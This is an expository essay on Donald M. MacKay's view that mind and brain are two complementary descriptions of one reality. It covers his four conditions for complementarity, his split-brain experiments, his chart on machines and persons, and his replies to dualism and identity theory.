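# Donald M. MacKay's account of mind and brain as two complementary descriptions

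## What did MacKay mean by saying that experience is embodied in the brain?

Donald M. MacKay (1922–1987) was a British physicist and neuroscientist who studied for some forty years how conscious experience relates to the brain. He held that what people can report of their own experience and what scientists can report of those people's nerve cells are two descriptions of one reality. He said that brain activity *embodies* experience, roughly as the lit lamps of an electric sign embody its message. He opposed both the view that the mind is a separate thing acting on the brain and the view that minds are nothing but brains.

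MacKay came from Lybster, in the far north of Scotland, and took a physics degree at St Andrews in 1943. He then worked on radar at the Admiralty for three years, according to Coghill's *Behind the eye* (2023). From 1946 to 1960 he lectured in physics at King's College London, where his research on fast electronic computers led him to information theory, the mathematical study of signals and what they carry, and then to the brain. DeLashmutt's *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay* dates his move to Keele University to 1960. He helped establish its Department of Communication and Neuroscience and stayed until he retired in 1982. In 1986, already ill with cancer, he gave the Gifford Lectures at Glasgow, an endowed series on what one can say about God without appeal to revelation. He died the next year. His widow and frequent co-worker, Valerie MacKay, edited the transcripts into the book *Behind the Eye*,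 according to a long review of it, *An I Behind the Eye* (1992).

### The two stories

The mind-body problem arises even in simple actions. A woman decides to move her finger, the finger moves, and her decision seems to be the cause. But physiologists can trace the movement back through muscle and nerve to earlier events in her brain, and every event simple enough for them to study has a physical antecedent. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, the text of a London lecture, MacKay (1953) asked where the decision fits in if that chain is complete. The mind also depends on the body, since a drug or a blow to the head can change what someone thinks, and even their character.

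In *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, MacKay (1985) asked his readers to picture a very long blackboard with two columns. The first, which he called the I-story, lists statements such as "I see a sheet of paper", "I feel sorry for Joe" or "I believe that the cat is outside". These were his starting data, each a fact that the person "would be lying to deny". Feelings that are hard to put into words are also data, though the list covers them imperfectly. The second column, the brain-story, describes the same person in terms of nerve cells and their patterns of firing. MacKay also called it the O-story, for "outside" or "observer".

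MacKay worded the phrase about lying carefully because he did not want to join the long philosophical argument over whether people have "privileged access" to their own minds. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, quotes him proposing "obliged access" as a better label, since honest people are not free to leave such facts off the list.

MacKay also thought that we know the I-story first. A brain scientist can learn the brain-story only through her own experience of reading dials, looking down microscopes and studying journals. He therefore complained that materialism stands reality on its head, because "what we know first and foremost are the facts of the I-Story" (quoted in the Gifford Lectures' summary of *Behind the Eye*). This is a fair point about evidence, but a materialist could accept it and still hold that only the things we find out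 about by looking, including brains, exist.

Brain scientists connect the two columns by a working assumption ("and it is no more", MacKay added) that for each fact in the I-story there is something to tell in the brain-story. This is the *correlate* of the experience, meaning whatever must be true of your nervous system when you have that experience and would not be true otherwise. The match need not be one to one, since several different states of neural activity might all go with exactly the same experience of seeing the sheet of paper. But under this assumption, your experience cannot change without a change in your brain.

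Some summaries describe a stricter match than MacKay did in 1985. Coghill assumes a one-to-one match when he sets out MacKay's argument about free will. In the Gifford Lectures' summary, the two stories describe an "isomorphic" reality, which suggests a point-for-point match. MacKay's looser version is much easier to believe, since nobody supposes that a page looks different whenever one brain cell fires a moment late.

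### A brain on the table

MacKay used a science-fiction story to show how strange the correlation is. A surgeon takes your brain out of your skull and keeps it alive in a portable container, joined to your body by a long cord that carries all its connections and supplies. The cord adds no delays or stray signals, so you presumably go on having more or less normal experience. The surgeon then puts the container in front of you among other objects, perhaps including other people's brains. You have probes, electrical stimulators, and instruments for watching the results. You can prod anything else in the physical universe and nothing odd happens. But when you prod your own brain, you see flashes of light, feel sick or elated, or find yourself thinking strange thoughts.

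The cable from the brain on the table to your body might seem to explain why you have bizarre experiences when a current is applied to that brain. MacKay therefore imagined blocking the relevant connections, leaving only the blood supply, and applying the current to the same spot. On his working assumption, you would have the same experiences, provided that the current set off the same patterns of activity. Whatever ideas passed through your mind would still show up as changing physical activity in the "two handfuls of neural tissue" on the table.

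MacKay did not mention who holds the stimulator at this stage. If the block covers the nerves for sight and movement, you can neither see the container nor work the probe, so a colleague will have to work it for you. This does not change the point that your experience goes with the tissue, wherever the tissue is.

MacKay drew two conclusions from this. The first was that it makes sense to ask where in the brain the direct correlate of experience lies, because there is something you could do to find out. The second was that no conceivable advance in brain science could explain why this small lump, out of all the matter in the universe, has this relation to what you feel. Researchers had plenty of promising correlates. Connections between cells can change when both cells are active at once, which is a plausible basis for memory, and large groups of cells can change state together, rather like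 a flame spreading through gas. But none of this explains why the brain is linked to experience and the heart is not. MacKay called this an "ontological mystery", a brute fact about being a person that we must simply learn to live with.

The story spells out the working assumption but gives no separate reason to accept it, as MacKay more or less acknowledged. Someone who believes that the brain acts on a distinct mind would predict the same flashes and nausea, with or without the cable. MacKay also asserts, more than he argues, that the mystery is permanent. He may be right, but "no conceivable advance" is a strong claim about a science that, by his own description, was only beginning to learn about our physical embodiment.

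MacKay used "embodied" as an alternative to "interacting". He meant that brain activity is the physical form that deciding takes. A decision therefore does not act on the brain from outside, as it would if mind and brain interacted, and there is no point of contact to search for. Norman quotes MacKay's description of the link as "a relationship more intimate than that of cause-and-effect". MacKay was a Christian, and the word was compatible with his hope of resurrection. He thought that the destruction of the brain would end a person's experience in this space and time, but that their creator could still embody the same person afresh.

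### People think, brains do not

In the 1952 lecture MacKay responded to a popular joke that a mass of wireless valves could never fall in love. He said that a mass of nerve cells never does either, because it is the person who falls in love. He thought it just as confused to deny that the cells are in love, because the denial treats the idea as something that might have been true. Philosophers call this a category mistake, applying a word to the wrong kind of thing, as in asking how much the number seven weighs. In the Gifford Lectures he pleaded for "semantic hygiene" and called it "not so much false as nonsense" to say that one's brain thinks. Something certainly goes on in the brain when a person thinks, but it is the correlate, or embodiment, of the thinking, and the word "think" belongs to the description of the person.

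"Nonsense" may be too strong. Norman, who sides with MacKay, imagines a golfer who says that her driver is grouchy at the first tee and petrified of water, and he allows that her talk is meaningful as long as she uses a little imagination. If so, it is hard to see why a neurologist who says that the brain "decides" is talking gibberish. The rule is more useful as a guard against bad inferences. It would be a mistake to infer that thought happens somewhere else because a surgeon sees only cells, or that nobody was thinking because a physiologist can account for every cell's firing.

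### Where the correlate might lie

MacKay had applied the same reasoning to the search for a seat of the mind as early as 1951. In a passage that Norman reproduces, he compared people who look for the soul in a single organ, and people who take the nervous system apart and report finding no soul, to a man looking for the "residence of triangularity" among the separate dots of a triangular pattern.

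MacKay did not expect to find a special kind of cell for consciousness. As far as he knew in 1985, no part of the human brain works on different physiological principles from the rest, or from the brains of lower animals. Nerve cells are very unlike the switches in a digital computer, because a cell's chance of firing varies continuously with the timing and layout of hundreds or thousands of incoming signals. But this is true of all nerve cells, including those whose loss leaves consciousness intact.

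MacKay looked for the embodiment of experience in the organisation of the whole brain. A thermostat is a simple system with a goal. It compares the temperature of the room with a setting and switches the heater on or off to close the difference. A more complex system would have many possible courses of action, and a supervisory level that chooses which goals to pursue and which should give way when two conflict. If this level could also form a picture of itself, including its own way of evaluating things, and evaluate that too, the system's behaviour could show many of the features that people take as signs of self-consciousness. MacKay hypothesised that a self-supervising, self-evaluating system of this sort is the part of the brain that must be working for us to have conscious experience at all. He did not claim that a machine built to this plan must be conscious.

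MacKay offered suggestive clinical evidence. Damage to quite small structures deep in the brain can abolish consciousness, even though the rest of the brain can still organise complex movements. Surgeons can remove large areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the patient stays conscious but loses certain senses or movements. This is evidence against the idea that consciousness simply varies with the amount of working cortex. It does not show that the deep structures evaluate anything, because they might be necessary only in the way that a power supply is necessary to a radio.

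### The split-brain experiment

Split-brain patients seemed to offer a more direct test. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, in the hope of keeping seizures on one side. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (Schechter, 2018) covers the history. What a person sees to the left of the point of gaze goes first to the right hemisphere, while speech usually depends on the left. After the operation, a patient may therefore be unable to name an object shown on the left but able to pick it out with the left hand. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry concluded that such a patient is in effect two persons in one skull. MacKay expected less of a division, with two systems that can each pursue a goal under a single system that sets and revises the priorities.

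According to Norman, MacKay tested patients at Sperry's laboratory in 1980 and reported that the two halves of the brain came into conflict only at the "executive" level, over carrying out goals. He and Valerie MacKay published a further experiment in *Nature* in 1982. As de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Split-Brain*, the MacKays flashed a digit to the left of the gaze of one patient, known as Joe, so that his right hemisphere received it. Joe guessed aloud, using his left hemisphere. His left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, then pointed up if the digit was higher than his guess and down if it was lower, until he said the right digit. The two halves could evidently pass information and instructions to each other through voice and hand, and the MacKays saw no sign of two separate sets of priorities. MacKay wrote in 1985 that the halves can sustain independent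 and even conflicting goals, with "a form of low-level dialogue" between them, but that nothing indicates that the topmost level has split.

The result fits almost any view. de Haan and colleagues remark that it looks like two conscious agents talking, which is nearly the opposite of what MacKay wanted. They add that it could equally be one agent who knows the digit, has trouble saying it, and uses the pointing to find the word. Harmony in a guessing game is also weak evidence about who sets the priorities, since any two people playing one share a goal. Coghill reports that the MacKays could get the halves to compete, but only up to a point, after which they came back together. Even the MacKays did not regard this as conclusive.

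Later research partly supports MacKay. De Haan and colleagues find that perception is largely divided in split-brain patients, but the control of action often is not. Patients can report that a flash occurred, and where, anywhere in the visual field, using either hand or words. One explanation is that connections below the cortex, which the surgery leaves intact, link the two hemispheres. MacKay placed his supervisory system in deep, undivided structures of this kind. But each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side, and the hemispheres may cue each other with tiny movements of the eyes or face. The reviewers agree that the evidence cannot settle whether such a patient is one conscious agent or two.

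A finding from a single patient needs extra caution because it depends so much on where the surgeon stopped cutting. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a man, BT, whose surgeon left a small part of the rear of the corpus callosum intact. On tasks that normally reveal the split between the hemispheres, BT performed like people who have not had the operation.

Two agents could still be one person. Schechter argues that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers who together make up one person, partly because neither can tell itself apart from the other. On that view, MacKay was right that the patient is one person but wrong that the patient has a single supervisor.

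### Machines

MacKay applied the two-column scheme to machines himself. A paper of 1962 contains a chart, which Norman reproduces, and which comes to this in simplified form:

| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical language** | A brain and body ("mass of cells") that carries signals and organises behaviour indicative of thinking | An automaton ("mass of wires and valves") that does the same |
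| **Personal language** | A person, who thinks, feels, hopes and fears | ? |

People who ask whether a machine can think are comparing the top right of the chart with the bottom left. MacKay replied that neither a box of valves nor a brain thinks, and that the question is whether anything belongs in the empty cell. He gave two conditions for filling it. First, the thing's behaviour must support a description in terms of thinking, hoping and so on, and that description must be loose enough to leave it more than one option. Second, we must be rationally able and willing to deal with it as we deal with another person. Once the behaviour is there, he thought, no further evidence could compel us, and anyone still hesitating would suffer from "not a failure of evidence, but a failure of nerve". Behavioural tests could not settle the matter because, as MacKay had argued ten years earlier, anyone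 who specifies a test exactly has in principle specified a mechanism that can pass it.

By 1985 MacKay was much less enthusiastic about the computer programs of the day. He described an actor, Bill Bloggs, playing Macbeth. The audience sees and hears Macbeth, but there is only one centre of awareness on the stage. MacKay then supposed that Bloggs was a secret agent. The real Bloggs hates classical music and capitalists and has a thriving family, while his cover is a conservative bachelor who loves the classics. Bloggs can improvise in this character indefinitely and fool us completely, but no new person exists. MacKay saw no better reason to count an extra person when a machine acts a part wholly by rule. He aimed this argument at the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 had proposed calling a computer intelligent if its answers could pass for a human being's. MacKay wrote that a satisfying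 exchange of messages no more proves that the artificial person is real than a visit to the toy shop proves that Santa Claus is.

When Bloggs plays Macbeth convincingly, no new person comes into existence, so a convincing performance is not enough to make one. But we already know that Bloggs is there doing the acting. The example therefore doesn't settle whether there is anybody there when a machine performs convincingly, which is what we want to know.

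MacKay did not find the argument conclusive, because rules may govern how a thing is built without governing how it works. At least one genetically programmable process, ordinary human reproduction, does produce conscious persons. He also denied that every machine amounts to a set of rules. A digital computer at a choice point follows a rule, whereas a slide rule, or in his view a nervous system, in effect runs a physical experiment and takes the result. Coghill, a computer scientist who attended the Gifford Lectures, thinks MacKay's preference for analogue machines was starting to look dated even then, because programmers were building reasoning under uncertainty into rule-based systems.

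MacKay's view of artificial persons hardly changed in thirty years. In 1952, asked whether an artificial personality could ever be fully human, he gave the old Scots answer, "Not proven". In 1985 he saw "no technical reason to deny (or to assert)" that an artificial information system could be the brain of a conscious person. He called the question genuinely open, and he still would not say that such a system would think.

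## When are two descriptions complementary and not contradictory?

The I-story and the brain-story share almost no vocabulary, yet MacKay held that both could be true and complete. He needed a general account of how this is possible, because otherwise anyone caught in a contradiction could escape it by calling the two statements "complementary". MacKay (1974) raised this objection himself in *“Complementarity” in Scientific and Theological Thinking*, writing that the word is empty until we can say which pairs of statements do not qualify. He first gave the paper at a 1969 conference on science and religion in Birmingham, and much of it concerns theology, but he presented complementarity as a logical relation that could hold between descriptions of anything.

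### The four conditions

MacKay published his definition in 1958 and revised it slightly in the 1974 paper. Two or more descriptions are complementary when:

1. They have a common reference, meaning that they describe the same things or events.
2. Each is in principle exhaustive.
3. They make different assertions.
4. They differ because the key terms in each have preconditions that rule out those of the other.

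Complementary descriptions must refer to the same thing, but establishing that they do does not require a neutral description of it. Suppose one person is reading a flashing advertisement while another studies the physics of its lamps. They can check that they mean the same thing by calling out "There it is" and "Now it's gone" until neither has any doubt. A fable and its moral do not meet this condition, because "crime does not pay" is a generalisation and does not report any event in the story.

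MacKay used "exhaustive" in an unusual sense. He called a description exhaustive if removing everything it lists from the situation would leave nothing behind. An engineer's account of a telegraph signal is exhaustive in this sense, because without its electrical features there would be no signal. But the account leaves out the message, just as every complementary description leaves out something that could be said about its subject.

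MacKay also used "exhaustive" in a stronger sense. He wrote that each side's explanations form a chain of causes with no gap that the other side's concepts could fill. This does not follow from the removal test. A brain scientist could list every event in a brain and label some of them "random", a category that MacKay explicitly allowed. The list would pass the test, because removing everything on it would leave no brain activity, but it would not rule out that something outside the list had influenced the random events.

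Two descriptions are complementary only if they make different assertions, so synonymous statements do not qualify. MacKay's example is "My pen is black" and "Ma plume est noire", which make the same assertion in two languages (Coghill, 2023, *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*).

The condition about preconditions distinguishes complementary descriptions from contradictory ones. "To the left of" has no exact meaning until someone chooses a viewpoint. If one observer says a lamp is to the left of a tree and another observer on the far side says it is to the right, they do not contradict each other. They would if they were standing in the same spot.

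For two descriptions to be complementary, MacKay also required that changing or removing at least one feature of one description would force a change in the other. Independent statements don't meet this requirement, because either can change while the other stays the same. He called the requirement a weak constraint "but not a negligible one".

### Two points in space

An example from geometry shows how the conditions work together. Point P is at (2, 3, 0) and point Q is at (2, 3, 5), where the numbers give distance east, distance north and height. A plan, drawn from above, leaves out height, so both points appear as a single mark at (2, 3). An elevation, drawn from the south, shows only distance east and height, so P appears at (2, 0) and Q at (2, 5), five units above it.

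Someone with only the plan will report that P and Q are in the same place, and someone with only the elevation will report that they are in different places. One of them would have to be wrong if space had just two dimensions, but in three dimensions each is right about what their drawing can show. Both drawings pass the removal test, since removing P and Q would leave both sheets blank. The plan shows both points and omits only a relation between them, the five units of height. Photographs of the front and back of a building would not work as an example, because they show different parts of it.

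MacKay (1968), in *What Makes a Contradiction?*, used letters where this example has numbers, and added the example of an airport radar operator. Two aircraft can meet on the operator's flat screen without colliding if one is flying above the other. An operator who had never heard of height could work out that it exists after seeing this happen often enough. MacKay concluded that an apparent contradiction is "the logical indicator of an unsuspected dimension" when experience supports both sides. He added that logic alone can never prove that two statements about the real world conflict, because the proof always assumes some number of dimensions.

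This idea seems to let people explain away any contradiction. For example, a man whom witnesses place in both Wick and London at noon could appeal to an extra dimension. MacKay tried to prevent this by requiring people who call two accounts complementary to say how the standpoints differ, and people who allege a contradiction to show that there is no relevant difference. This is easy with P and Q, because height is measured in units and an aircraft can climb. It is much less clear what would count as measuring along the further "logical dimension" that MacKay says separates the personal from the physical.

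### The eye, the sign and the computer

MacKay's simplest example is a row of street lamps. If you look straight down the row with only your left eye, the distant, fainter lamps appear to the left of the brighter ones, and with only your right eye they appear to the right. The two views would be irreconcilable in a flat world, but with both eyes open you see one row of lamps going off into the distance. Together the views give you depth, which neither gives you alone, and you have to take it into account because you must walk farther to reach the lamps that look farther away.

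We can hold two complementary views at the same time. In the street lamp example, we use both eyes at once, and their views are complementary because they could not both be correct from any single point. Similarly, a proofreader can notice the meaning of a passage and a misprint in it at the same moment, and this is no objection to MacKay's account.

Descriptions in words are harder to combine, because we can consider only one at a time. MacKay compared this to looking separately at the two halves of a stereoscopic picture of a leafy forest. Trees that stand out in the combined view may be invisible in either half. He thought some subjects might be too complex for anyone to take in as a whole. If people are such a subject, we could have both descriptions and still never grasp how they fit together.

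Describing an electric sign takes two vocabularies, whereas the views from both eyes can be described in the same terms of left and right. Norman quotes a 1955 paper in which MacKay imagined that lamp number 57 on the sign has gone out. The explanation for that is electrical. But if the sign displays a false statement, "it is no good accusing the electrician of incompetence". The terms of the question determine what kind of answer will do. The reader's description of the sign doesn't include any lamps that the electrician's leaves out, and it would be pointless to search the wiring for the place where the message enters.

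MacKay imagined a computer solving a mathematical problem. A mathematician explains its behaviour by the equations and the conditions imposed on them, while an engineer explains the same behaviour by tracing causes and effects through the transistors. Each claims to explain everything that happens, yet neither even mentions what the other regards as the key factors. They may have exactly the same evidence, so "standpoint" here means the set of categories that an observer is ready to use, rather than a position in space.

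A critic might reply that the mathematician has more data because he knows mathematics. MacKay answered that the mathematician brings this knowledge to the machine, and that everyone gets the same data from the machine itself. One person could know both subjects and choose between them according to the question. People sometimes see the higher level better with less information, as when they step back from a tapestry.

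A standpoint can also be wrong. If you think you are hearing Morse code and it turns out to be a fly, you have made a mistake, not discovered a complementary aspect of the fly. If a key transistor in the computer fails, the engineer should warn the mathematician not to trust the results. But the engineer's account covers an incorrect calculation as completely as a correct one, so only someone using mathematical standards can tell them apart.

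### Higher and lower levels

Unlike the plan and the elevation, the two descriptions of a sign are not on a par. Suppose that a shop sign spells OPEN in a hundred lamps. If one lamp fails, the electrician's description changes, but passers-by will probably still read OPEN. The owner, however, cannot change the message to SHUT without changing which lamps are lit. MacKay made the same point about print, where many particles of ink can go missing without altering the list of letters, but nobody can remove a letter without altering the ink. He called this relation *hierarchic complementarity*, and his working assumption about experience and its correlate in the brain has the same pattern. Philosophers now call this kind of dependence supervenience.

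Coghill offers a good counterexample to the idea that a message is fixed by its marks alone. An antique dealer who is watching tennis hears "He's taken the set" just as a player wins a set and a customer buys some plates. The sentence can mean either thing, so its meaning can switch while its physical form stays the same. Likewise, the message on a sign depends on more than its lamps. The example is a weaker objection to MacKay's view of the brain, because the dealer's own brain presumably changes when he switches from one meaning to the other.

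Hierarchy also creates a problem for the second condition. A computer has power supplies and regulators that have no mathematical meaning, so the mathematician's account does not exhaust the machine. MacKay answered in a footnote that the higher description need only be complementary to "the appropriate part" of the lower one. The I-story needs the same allowance, since your brain keeps you breathing during dreamless sleep. At most, the I-story exhausts the brain activity that is the correlate of experience. For that activity, it passes the removal test by definition, because MacKay defined the correlate as whatever would not be true if you were not having the experience.

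### Alexander's dilemma

The philosopher Peter Alexander attacked MacKay's idea in the journal *Mind* in 1956. He disputed the claim that scientific and religious accounts refer to "the very same data", but his argument applies just as well to mind and brain. As Norman quotes him, Alexander asked whether the two descriptions deal with the same features of a situation. If they do, each should translate exactly into the other, and in theory we need only one. If they deal with different features, there are features that science cannot deal with. Alexander thought MacKay wavered between these positions, and preferred to say openly that science cannot deal with everything.

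MacKay replied in 1957 that Alexander was wrong to picture a situation as dividing into features in only one way. He proposed thinking of it as a pattern of events in space and time, which different descriptions can each cover completely while picking out different aspects. He again used a geometrical example, in which a point-by-point projection onto a horizontal plane omits none of the points but does omit the vertical aspect. He said we need complementary statements whenever our concepts have fewer "logical" dimensions than the thing we are describing.

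Norman calls Alexander's criticism a misunderstanding. This seems unfair, because by MacKay's own account the plan leaves out how far Q is above P. In 1974 MacKay allowed that it is "tempting (and often harmless)" to say that something is left out, so long as we remember that the omissions are relations and not parts. He had accepted that science leaves something out, but made this less alarming, since there can be more to say about a person even if physiology can explain every nerve cell.

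But the reply works only where we already know that what was left out is a relation among the things listed. The height of Q above P obviously is one. The dispute is over whether the feel of a headache is a relation among nerve cells, or an aspect of their activity in some similar sense.

The term "complementary" is easy to misapply, as Norman's example shows. Two boys blow up a toilet with a lump of sodium. Norman says that chemistry can explain the explosion but is almost irrelevant to questions like "What is Dad going to say?" This is true, but Dad's remarks are a later event, so a description of them fails MacKay's first condition.

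After MacKay replied, Alexander returned to the subject in the same journal with *MacKay on Complementary Descriptions* (1958). He also gave a paper at the Birmingham conference.

### Bedau, Bohr and the meaning of the word

Most scientists knew the word "complementarity" from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Light and matter behave like waves in some experiments and like particles in others. Bohr proposed in the 1920s that the wave and particle descriptions are complementary, because each applies only in its own experimental setup and no one can use both setups at once.

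The American philosopher Hugo Bedau, who also spoke at Birmingham, thought that everyone else was borrowing Bohr's prestige. Bedau (1974), in *Complementarity and the Relation Between Science and Religion*, argued that outside physics the term "complementarity" is "all but unintelligible" unless its users model it on Bohr's. He thought the older meanings could not help. Complementary angles add up to 90 degrees and complementary colours neutralise each other, and in both cases the word normally applies to pairs, whereas MacKay allowed any number of descriptions. Bohr's idea was also meant to remove a paradox, and Bedau saw no paradox for complementarity to remove when a building has both a floor plan and an elevation.

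Bedau was not much more impressed by attempts to apply Bohr's idea to mind and body. He considered hunger, which some theories place in a particular part of the brain and another infers only from what hungry people are aware of. One can construct a paradox from this, but he found it "somewhat contrived for the occasion".

MacKay answered that such critics had the history backwards. Bohr took the word "complementary", which people already understood, and used it to classify a puzzling relation. The general relation is logical, and understanding it requires no physics. To show that Bohr's case is only one instance, MacKay traced it to mathematics that also applies to sound.

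An engineer can describe a sound by how it varies over time or by the frequencies that make it up, and a calculation called the Fourier transformation turns one description into the other. A very brief sound, such as a pistol shot, contains a very wide range of frequencies. A tone with one exact frequency would have to go on for ever. If Δt is the spread of the sound in time and Δν its spread in frequency, their product has a fixed minimum:

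Δν · Δt ≥ 1/4π

The exact number depends on how one defines the spread. So far this is pure mathematics. Physics comes in with the experimental finding that a particle's energy E is proportional to the frequency of the corresponding wave, E = hν, where h is Planck's constant. Multiplying the inequality by h gives

ΔE · Δt ≥ h/4π

which is one form of the uncertainty principle in quantum physics. The more exactly we specify an event's energy, the less exactly we can specify its time. MacKay regarded time and frequency as complementary in basically the same sense as a plan and an elevation, with neither on a higher level.

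The derivation supports MacKay's claim that exact uses of two terms can exclude each other, without relying on physics. But the comparison with a plan is loose, because nobody can recover the height of Q from the plan. The Fourier transformation is reversible, so a complete description of a sound in time fixes its complete description in frequency. Alexander would call these two descriptions translations of each other.

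MacKay has the better argument about the meaning of "complementary". He stated his conditions for using the term, and it isn't unintelligible just because the physicist Niels Bohr used it differently. Bohr is also an odd standard of clarity, since Bedau himself quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's complaint that neither Bohr nor his followers had been able to explain the principle of complementarity.

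Bedau's remark about the building is harder to answer. MacKay agreed that normal two-eyed vision involves no feeling of contradiction, and he did not think complementarity required one. But the relation of mind to brain puzzles people, while plans and street lamps do not, so the analogies may leave out whatever makes that relation puzzling.

### How far the analogies carry over

An outsider can inspect everything in these examples. One person can read a sign and then take it apart, and MacKay insisted that the mathematician and the engineer could be the same person. The I-story is different because a surgeon who looks at your brain cannot come to have your experience by switching from electrical to personal categories. She can watch and listen to you and conclude that you see a sheet of paper, but that is still an observer's description of you. MacKay thought the observer's standpoint was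 perfectly good, and our best evidence for it may be that treating other people as conscious keeps making sense.

There are therefore three descriptions to relate: your own report of your experience, someone else's description of you as a person, and the brain-story. The sign and the computer are good models of how an outsider's personal description of you relates to the brain-story, but not of how either relates to the experience itself. MacKay distinguished the standpoints of "actor" and "spectator" as early as 1951, so he knew that they were unlike. In the story of the brain on the table, one person occupies both standpoints. Even there, you do not get your experience by reading the tissue in a new way, because you were already having it before you looked.

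A sign also needs a reader. Lamps that spell OPEN carry a message because people share a code, and in a town where nobody could read, they would be just a pattern of lights. But a headache hurts whether or not anybody interprets the sufferer's brain. We can't solve this by imagining a reader inside the head, because we would then have to explain that reader's experience too. The analogy still shows that experience varies with the brain, as the message depends on the lamps, but it doesn't explain why there is any experience at all.

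MacKay did not discuss these two differences in the 1974 paper. The limit he conceded there concerns computers. People more or less agree on what counts as a breakdown in a computer, but with human beings this is often unclear, and psychologists' own spiritual situation can affect what they regard as normal. He also repeated a warning from 1953 that complementarity is "no universal panacea". He thought it was fairly easy to show that two statements might be complementary, but difficult to find a rigorous way of detecting when they are not.

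## How does the account differ from dualism and identity theory?

In 1977 the philosopher Karl Popper and the physiologist John Eccles published a defence of the view that mind and brain are distinct things that act on each other. In the same year the philosopher of science Mario Bunge argued in the journal *Neuroscience* that the mind is an activity of the brain. MacKay replied to all three in 1978 with "Selves and Brains", a paper in the same journal. According to Norman, MacKay had not actively compared his position with its rivals before. MacKay thought that both sides went wrong less in what they affirmed than in "what they think they must deny", and he proposed a third option that would keep what each side cared about. He later called his position *comprehensive realism*.

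### The pianist and the piano

Popper and Eccles (1977), in *The Self and its Brain*, gave the example of writing a difficult letter, in which the writer's mind acts on the writer's body and then, through a chain of physical events, on the reader's mind. Popper compared the self to a pianist playing a piano or a driver driving a car. He also argued that no physical theory could explain how people use language to describe and argue. Eccles proposed that the self-conscious mind changes patterns of activity in particular brain centres, and that the mind, rather than the nerve cells, gives experience its unity. Both admitted that they knew very little about how mind and brain interact. Closer to Truth, in *Popper and Eccles Interactionist Dualism*, notes that the two men never fully reconciled their halves of the book, and that their proposed mechanism has not won acceptance.

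Bunge divided the possible views into ten, five that treat mind and brain as one thing and five that treat them as two, and rejected all except "emergentist materialism". On this view, mental states are states of the brain, specifically of large systems of cells. These systems have properties that no single cell has, such as the ability to think.

MacKay agreed with Popper and Eccles on the point they most wanted to protect, that a person's thinking and deciding sometimes determine what the body does. He held that he would be lying to deny this of himself. But he saw no reason to think this required two entities acting on each other. On his account, the I-story and the brain-story have different kinds of data and different categories, yet both can be about one person. Coghill reports that MacKay's slogan for this was "Duality without Dualism".

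MacKay did not think interactionism was incoherent, and in *Conscious Agency with Unsplit and Split Brains* (1980) he said that no scientific data rule it out. He objected that Eccles was adding entities without a demonstrated need. On a map of how information flows through the brain, Eccles would have to let some of the lines "terminate in thin air", where the mind takes over. MacKay expected every line to loop back, either inside the brain or through the outside world. He thought ordinary speech encourages the mistake of treating consciousness as a separate entity, since we talk of people losing consciousness as if it were a kind of fuel, but a wheel can lose its balance without losing any substance.

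This argument from simplicity only works if the simpler theory explains as much. Eccles could reply that it doesn't, because MacKay doesn't explain why brain activity goes with experience at all. But interactionists have the same gap. They can't explain why a mind should act on a brain and not on a heart, or why a small injury deep in the brain should end the mind's activity. MacKay therefore gives up very little explanatory power by leaving out the extra entity.

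MacKay was harder on Bunge, whom he accused of "hasty dogmatism". Bunge had dismissed idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, in a couple of lines. He had also rejected the idea that the mental and the bodily are aspects of a single entity, arguing that nobody had yet formulated it clearly and in agreement with the natural sciences. Bunge responded in 1979 with a letter that Norman calls scathing. He disliked seeing his position presented as an extreme, and Norman suggests that he was particularly offended to be accused of dogmatism by a man who had written several Christian books. The journal allowed MacKay a brief reply.

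Bunge had some grounds for complaint. He and MacKay both looked for the physical basis of mind in the organisation of large systems of cells, so their views were not complete opposites. Bunge's demand for a clear account of "aspects" was also reasonable, and it applied to MacKay, who used the word himself.

### Is a thought a brain process?

Identity theory is an older and plainer form of the claim that the mind is something the brain does. U. T. Place published "Is Consciousness a Brain Process?" in the *British Journal of Psychology* in 1956, immediately after a paper by MacKay. As Norman explains, Place distinguished between using "is" to define something, as in "a bachelor is an unmarried man", and using it to say what something consists of, as in "this table is an old packing case". We have to look at the table to find out whether the second statement is true. Place thought that "consciousness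 is a brain process" might be true in the same way as the statement about the table, or the statement that lightning is a motion of electric charges.

J. J. C. Smart went further in 1959. He said he meant "strict identity", and that someone who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is not reporting anything "irreducibly psychical". He did not expect more experiments to settle the question. He compared people who accept all the evidence and still deny the identity to Philip Gosse, the Victorian naturalist who held that God had created the world with the fossils already in the rocks. Gosse's theory could not be refuted by any evidence, but it was needlessly complicated. MacKay could not easily dismiss this argument, because he had used a very similar one against Eccles.

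MacKay never answered Place or Smart directly. Norman thinks MacKay would have accused them of confusing two languages, as people do when they say (or deny) that nerve cells fall in love. MacKay made the same point about an electronic calculator. The calculator might be solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0, which has two roots, 2 and 3. The hardware does not "have two roots", although the existence of two roots has definite consequences for what the hardware does.

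Place and Smart's reply to this was that two expressions can differ in meaning and still name one thing, as "table" and "packing case" do. Smart accepted that we do not normally call an experience swift or circular, as we might a movement of molecules in the brain. He attributed this to our habits of speech, and thought we could extend them if the experience and the movement turned out to be the same thing.

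The example of the cells in love also misrepresents identity theory. Identity theorists say that feeling in love is an activity of brain cells, which does not imply that the cells are in love. Similarly, a committee's vote to close a school may consist of nine raised arms without any of the arms having voted.

The calculator is a better example, but it works because an equation is abstract. The same equation can be in a thousand machines at once, so it cannot be identical with the hardware of any of them. A headache, by contrast, is an event that begins at noon and ends at two. It is more like one machine's solving of the equation on a particular afternoon, and it seems natural to say that this solving is an electrical process.

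In the 1980 chapter MacKay also denied that conscious experience shows us what is happening in our brains. He said that anyone who wants to know that has to use instruments, like everybody else. This is true, but it does not show that experience and brain activity are different things. People recognised lightning long before they knew about electric charges. The psychologist Thomas Ludwig, an admirer of MacKay, watched traces of his own brain activity in MacKay's laboratory. He argued that his thoughts could not simply be that activity, since he had known nothing about it until he saw the traces. Norman replies that this does not follow, because if you call whoever wrote a paper an idiot, you have insulted that person even if you did not know who it was.

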